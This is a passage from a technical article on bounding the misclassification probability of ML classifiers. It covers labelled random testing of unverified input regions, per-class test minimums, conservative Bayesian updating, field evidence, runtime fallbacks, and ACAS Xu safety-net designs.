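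The functional safety standard IEC 61508 lists further assumptions behind the formula, including independent tests and a reliable way to notice failures. A reactor protection system meets both fairly easily, because it resets after each shutdown and nearly every test demand should trigger a shutdown. A camera does not reset between frames, and nobody knows whether its classifier was right until someone labels the image. Labeling therefore takes the most effort in random testing of classifiers.

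### Testing the unverified region as one class

An assessor who already has good evidence about most cells can save labels by testing only the rest. In the worked allocation, the empty and skipped cells together hold 0.027 of the operational mass. The assessor can treat them as one large class, draw operational inputs at random, and label only those that fall in it, since checking which cell an input falls in requires no label.

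If the classifier gets 300 such inputs right, its error rate in the region is below about 0.01 with 95% confidence. The region then contributes at most

0.027 × 0.01 = 0.00027

to pmi, a hundredth of what the worst-case rule assigns to it. Finding 300 inputs from the region takes about 300/0.027, or 11,000, operational inputs, but the other 10,700 need no labels.

A perfect score is unlikely if the region resembles the singleton cells, where the classifier got 3% wrong, because it would then make about nine mistakes in 300 inputs. The table shows that a few mistakes make little difference. The last column counts cross-boundary cells and inputs outside the ODD as failures and uses the measured rate in the verified cells without adjustment.

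| Mistakes in 300 inputs | 95% bound on the region's error rate | Largest contribution to pmi | Resulting pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.0007 | 0.0076 |
| 9 | 0.052 | 0.0014 | 0.0083 |

Even with nine mistakes, the classifier would meet the earlier target of 0.01. Under the worst-case rule, it missed that target by a factor of more than three.

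The figure of 0.027 is itself an estimate, so it would normally need a second confidence bound. The assessor can avoid this by fixing the number of operational inputs instead of the number of labels. If none of 11,000 operational inputs falls in the region and produces a mistake, the rule of three bounds the region's contribution at 3/11,000, or about 0.00027, whatever the region's true probability mass.

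The list of cells in the region has to stay the same throughout the test, because moving a cell out after the classifier has failed there would hide the failure. The assessor also has to account for every input that falls in the region, including images on which the labellers cannot agree. Dropping those images would leave the hardest inputs out of the bound, so a cautious assessor counts them as classifier mistakes.

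The bound applies to the region as a whole, so after 300 successes, a group of cells with 1% of the region's mass could still fail every time. Such a group would now add at most 0.00027 to pmi, but it would add 0.0027 if its inputs became ten times as common. Protecting against such a change requires tests in particular classes.

### Spreading tests over rare classes

Bishop and Povyakalo propose a minimum number of tests for every class. At 99% confidence the minimum is five, because that is enough to stop the worst-case calculation from filling a class completely. In their example, bringing 50 very rare classes up to five tests each takes at most 250 extra tests, compared with the 4,600 already needed to show a pfd of 0.001.

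The extra tests keep the bound at 0.001 as long as no class becomes too common. A previously untested rare class can grow to a probability of 5/4,600, or about 0.0011. If all 50 grew that much, they would account for 5.4% of demands. Without the extra tests, all of those demands would count as failures in the worst case.

Five tests provide little evidence about a single class, since one that fails a third of the time would still have a 13% chance of passing all five. The rule works because the results limit the combined failure rates of all the classes. When each class's failure rate is multiplied by its number of tests, the sum across classes can be at most 4.6. A single rare class with a failure rate of 0.92 would reach that limit by itself, so the other 49 would all need failure rates of zero.

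Cells are hard to test individually because there are so many. The unit square with 50,000 evenly spread data points had about 28,000 empty cells, which would need 140,000 tests, and an image classifier has far too many cells to test. The assessor has to group cells into a manageable number of classes, for instance by weather or lighting, and draw the tests for each class from the inputs that occur in use.

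If the assessor can say how far a class's probability might rise, Bishop and Povyakalo recommend adding

extra tests = N × (possible increase in probability)

In the five-class example, N is 3,000, so allowing for the possibility that any class's probability might rise by 0.1 takes 300 extra tests per class. Adding 300 tests only to class 3, the rarest, raises the total by 10% and limits the worst-case bound to about 0.0023, compared with 0.040 without the extra tests. Adding 300 to each of the five classes raises the total by 50% and keeps the bound at 0.0010.

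The same analysis shows how many existing tests still count after the profile changes. When class 3 rises from 0.002 to 0.102 of demands, its six tests must make up about a tenth of a sample that matches the new profile. That sample can include only 59 of the 3,000 tests, so the other 2,941 are surplus. The 95% bound is 3.0/59, or 0.051, which matches the single-bin formula. Miller and colleagues had earlier suggested discarding tests that do not fit a new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo formally justified doing so.

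Sometimes the assessor knows only an upper limit on the probability of any class. The number of tests needed per class is then that limit divided by the target, times 4.6 for 99% confidence. With a limit of 0.01 and a target of 0.001, each class needs 46 tests, so a thousand classes need 46,000. Knowing the profile would reduce the total by about nine tenths.

### Updating beliefs from failure-free use

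An assessor with few labels may still have reasons to expect a low error rate. Bishop and colleagues combine such a belief with failure-free demands by extending their worst case for an expert who has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y. The doubt x now goes on a value z above y, which need not be 1. After n successes, the probability of failure on the next demand is

[ (1 − x) · y(1 − y)ⁿ + x · z(1 − z)ⁿ ] / [ (1 − x) · (1 − y)ⁿ + x · (1 − z)ⁿ ]

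with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. Before any tests, the worst z is 1, and it moves towards y as successes accumulate.

In the earlier example, with 99% prior confidence in a pfd of 0.0005, 50 successes brought the result down to 0.00057. With 90% confidence, the result starts at 0.100, falls to 0.0013 after 50 successes, and takes 500 to reach 0.00058.

These numbers would be hard to defend for an unverified region, but the same formula works with weaker beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the error rate in the empty and skipped cells is at most 0.05. The conservative estimate is 0.145 at first, 0.054 after ten correct answers from the region, and 0.051 after 50. The region's contribution to pmi falls from 0.0039 to 0.0014. Further successes hardly help, because the estimate cannot drop below 0.05. With 300 successes, the direct test gives an upper bound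 of 0.01 without any prior belief, so the Bayesian method is most useful when the assessor has only a few dozen labels.

The successes have to come from the region itself. Fifty ordinary operational inputs have a 25% chance of including none from a region with a probability mass of 0.027, and getting 50 from that region takes about 1,850 inputs on average. Crediting the region with 50 successes from anywhere assumes that the classifier behaves the same there as elsewhere, and the test should replace that assumption.

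Bishop and colleagues remove the floor by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. If the expert with 99% confidence in 0.0005 puts that probability at 50%, the figure after 50 successes is 0.00032. At 90%, it is 0.00012. They think experts could defend such a belief for a very simple system with some formal verification. An image classifier rarely fits that description, but a simple program that takes over when the classifier receives an unverified input could.

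### Evidence from the field

Field data are plentiful, but drivers do not report every misread sign. If they notice and report only a share s of the mistakes, then N inputs without a reported mistake give a bound of about 3/(sN). At s = 0.2, the assessor needs five times as many inputs for the same bound than if every mistake were reported. The value of s must be valid for the unverified region, where mistakes may be harder to notice.

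Rare conditions also tend to occur in runs. If 300 correct answers in the snow came from three journeys, and each journey counts as one result, the 95% bound on the error rate is 0.63 instead of 0.01. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined how even slight doubt about independence affects a conservative assessor's conclusions. Their model has two parameters, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case where outcomes never change from one test to the next, a system with a pfd of 0.001 passes any number of tests with probability 0.999, so tests after the first add no evidence.

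When the assessor in their examples gave a 5% chance to positive dependence, confidence in the target pfd rose and then fell as successes accumulated, as it did in Salako and Muhammad's later study. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that failures are unusually spread out, had no visible effect. Gathering inputs from many separate journeys therefore helps more than collecting more frames from the same ones.

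*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) sets out conditions under which test results from other settings can also count as evidence. One case is a stress test that contains more of the difficult types of demand than real use does. If the demands within each type are distributed as in use, and the test over-represents the types with higher failure rates, the failure rate in the test is at least as high as the rate in use.

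Suppose unverified cells supply 30% of the test inputs, and the classifier does no better on them than elsewhere. Then 3,000 tests without a mistake bound pmi at 0.001 as long as those cells' operational mass is below 30%. The assessor doesn't need a precise estimate of that mass, but does need evidence that the cells are at least as hard as the rest. Salako and colleagues attach a probability to such claims because an assessor can misjudge which demands are difficult. They find that some forms of the claim add much less confidence than others that sound almost the same.

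When the operational profile is uncertain, the assessor can update it separately from the error rates. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) propose a two-stage Bayesian inference based on a partition of the input space. The method is meant for cases where the profile in use differs from the one in testing or keeps changing. They tried it on constructed examples and real web services.

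A cell model benefits from estimating how often inputs fall in a region separately from how often the classifier errs there, because usage data need no labels. Suppose 270 of 10,000 recent inputs fell in the unverified region, and the classifier got all 50 labelled ones right. If the assessor began with all error rates equally likely, the expected error rate is now 1/52, or 0.019, and the region's expected contribution to the overall error rate is 0.027 × 0.019, or 0.0005. If 600 of the next 10,000 inputs fall in the region, and the assessor sets aside the older usage counts as out of date, the contribution rises to 0.0012 with no new labels. This assumes that the mix of inputs within the region has not changed.

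A manufacturer can also collect field data in stages, starting with a small fleet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculate how much future operation a period without accidents can support. If the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault is 90%, then after one accident-free period, the chance of no accident in the next five periods of the same length is at least 94%. If the prior probability is 50%, the same period supports future operation only a fifth as long, at 95% confidence.

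A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, the fleet needs only about 1.45 times the length of the accident-free period to accumulate another five times as much operation. The argument also holds only if the new vehicles operate like the old ones. A fleet that expands from a dry city to a snowy one will encounter cells that it never encountered in the first stage.

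### Sending unverified inputs to a fallback

Designers can stop the classifier from deciding in the remaining cells instead of proving that it works there. At runtime, the system can look up each input's cell in a list of verified cells. If the cell isn't listed, the system passes the input to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler, verified function.

The fallback's error rate then takes the place of the default value. Let r be the operational mass that goes to the fallback and b the fallback's error rate on those inputs. Let m be the share of unverified inputs that the check wrongly leaves with the classifier, all of which count as failures. The unverified cells contribute at most

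r × [(1 − m) × b + m]

In the worked allocation, the check can divert the empty, skipped and cross-boundary cells, so r is 0.029. It cannot divert inputs that are outside the ODD but look familiar, so those remain as failures, at 0.001. With a perfect check and a fallback that gets 5% wrong, the bound on pmi is

0.00388 + 0.029 × 0.05 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0063

If the check misses 5% of unverified inputs, the bound rises to 0.0077. A perfect check is realistic when each cell is a range of speeds and distances. When cells are regions of an image encoder's latent space, the encoder may place a graffiti-covered sign in the same cell as a clean one, and the check would then accept it.

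The fallback needs testing on the inputs it will receive. People may read 99.9% of ordinary signs correctly but far fewer of those that are half hidden or covered in stickers, so an average over all signs would make b too low.

### Hybrid designs for collision avoidance

The best-documented designs of this kind come from aviation. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, uses a table for its horizontal logic. For each encounter with another aircraft, the table either indicates no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It takes up several gigabytes, too much for typical onboard computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in less memory. The networks make mistakes, but the table gives the correct advisory for every state, so an assessor always has a label to check their output against.

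In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) kept the part of the table that the network could not reproduce. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining states into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they used formal verifiers to try to prove that the network could give only advisories the table allowed there. They put the boxes without a proof into a "safety net", a small extract of the table that the system consults first.

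In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that their two selected networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The share of boxes with a proof may differ from these agreement rates. The networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, while the table extracts took up 162 and 39 kilobytes.

Verification took longer. A fast verifier handled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes, but slower ones needed two to three days for the rest. Without fixed speeds, there would be about 37 billion boxes, and verifying them at the same rate would take centuries. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but the proofs do not cover this assumption.

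In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center replaced the proofs with an exhaustive check. Using simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, they ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored each point the networks got wrong. The grid contains every input the networks will ever receive, so the training data could also serve as test data, and the networks did not need to generalise to unseen inputs.

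| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both fit on current avionics hardware and run far faster than the required one advisory per second. In the vertical system, though, exceptions for about 2% of the points take up over 99% of the memory. The full standards would involve far more states, so a production version would be much larger.

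The guarantee depends on the system rounding each encounter to the nearest grid point before looking it up, so that all encounters in a cell get the same advisory. Each cell is therefore a class in which one test settles the result, an ideal that Hamlet and Taylor thought testers could not expect to find. But the test shows that the advisory is right only at the grid point, whereas the earlier proofs covered whole boxes. The two systems can still disagree elsewhere in the cell because the original tables interpolate between points.

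The share of grid points in a set of states is also different from the probability of meeting those states in operation. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five older ACAS Xu networks against the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where no manoeuvre was necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of states where a turn was necessary. A safety net for these networks would have to take over in at least 30% of the turning states, which matter most. If the fallback is an exact table, this only requires memory. If the fallback is less reliable, much of its use would be in the most dangerous situations.

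Boniol and colleagues object that storing exceptions offsets some of the compression and makes the system more complex. They need no fallback because they compress the table exactly, into a diagram of yes-or-no decisions that merges repeated patterns. One table of nearly 90 million states became a diagram with about 480,000 nodes.

Neither approach works directly for a traffic-sign classifier, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible image, and a list of exceptions would have to cover cells that no one has labelled. In practice, such a classifier can fall back on a cautious default, such as slowing down, or defer to a person.

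### When a fallback is worth its cost

A fallback can lower the bound while increasing the number of mistakes. Of 100,000 inputs in the worked allocation, 2,900 would go to the fallback. If the classifier's true error rate on those inputs is 3%, it would have made 87 mistakes. A fallback with a 5% error rate would make 145, leaving users slightly worse off. The bound still falls from 0.0339 to 0.0063 because the assessor has measured the fallback's error rate on these inputs but not the classifier's.

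The assessor can reduce this risk by testing the region first. If the classifier makes nine mistakes on 300 test inputs, its error rate there is below 5.2% with 95% confidence. A fallback with a known error rate of 5% would then hardly improve that bound, but one with an error rate of 0.1% would still lower it substantially.

A fallback that stops and asks a person also causes interruptions. If the system handles 97.1% of inputs by itself, a vehicle that reads 200 signs a day would make about six requests, possibly all in the same snowstorm. With an unverified mass close to 1, as for finely divided images, nearly every input would go to the fallback and the classifier would serve no purpose. An assessor should therefore report the share of diverted inputs beside pmi, since a designer can lower pmi just by diverting more inputs.

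Diverted inputs are also the ones that most need labels. The system can keep running the classifier on them in the background and record its answers without acting on them. Out of 11,000 operational inputs, the check would divert about 300, roughly the number needed to test the region. Someone independent should label them, because if the labels came from a driver who misreads 5% of the signs, even a perfect classifier would appear to have a 5% error rate. If the classifier does well enough, the designers can let it decide in those cells and send fewer inputs to the fallback.
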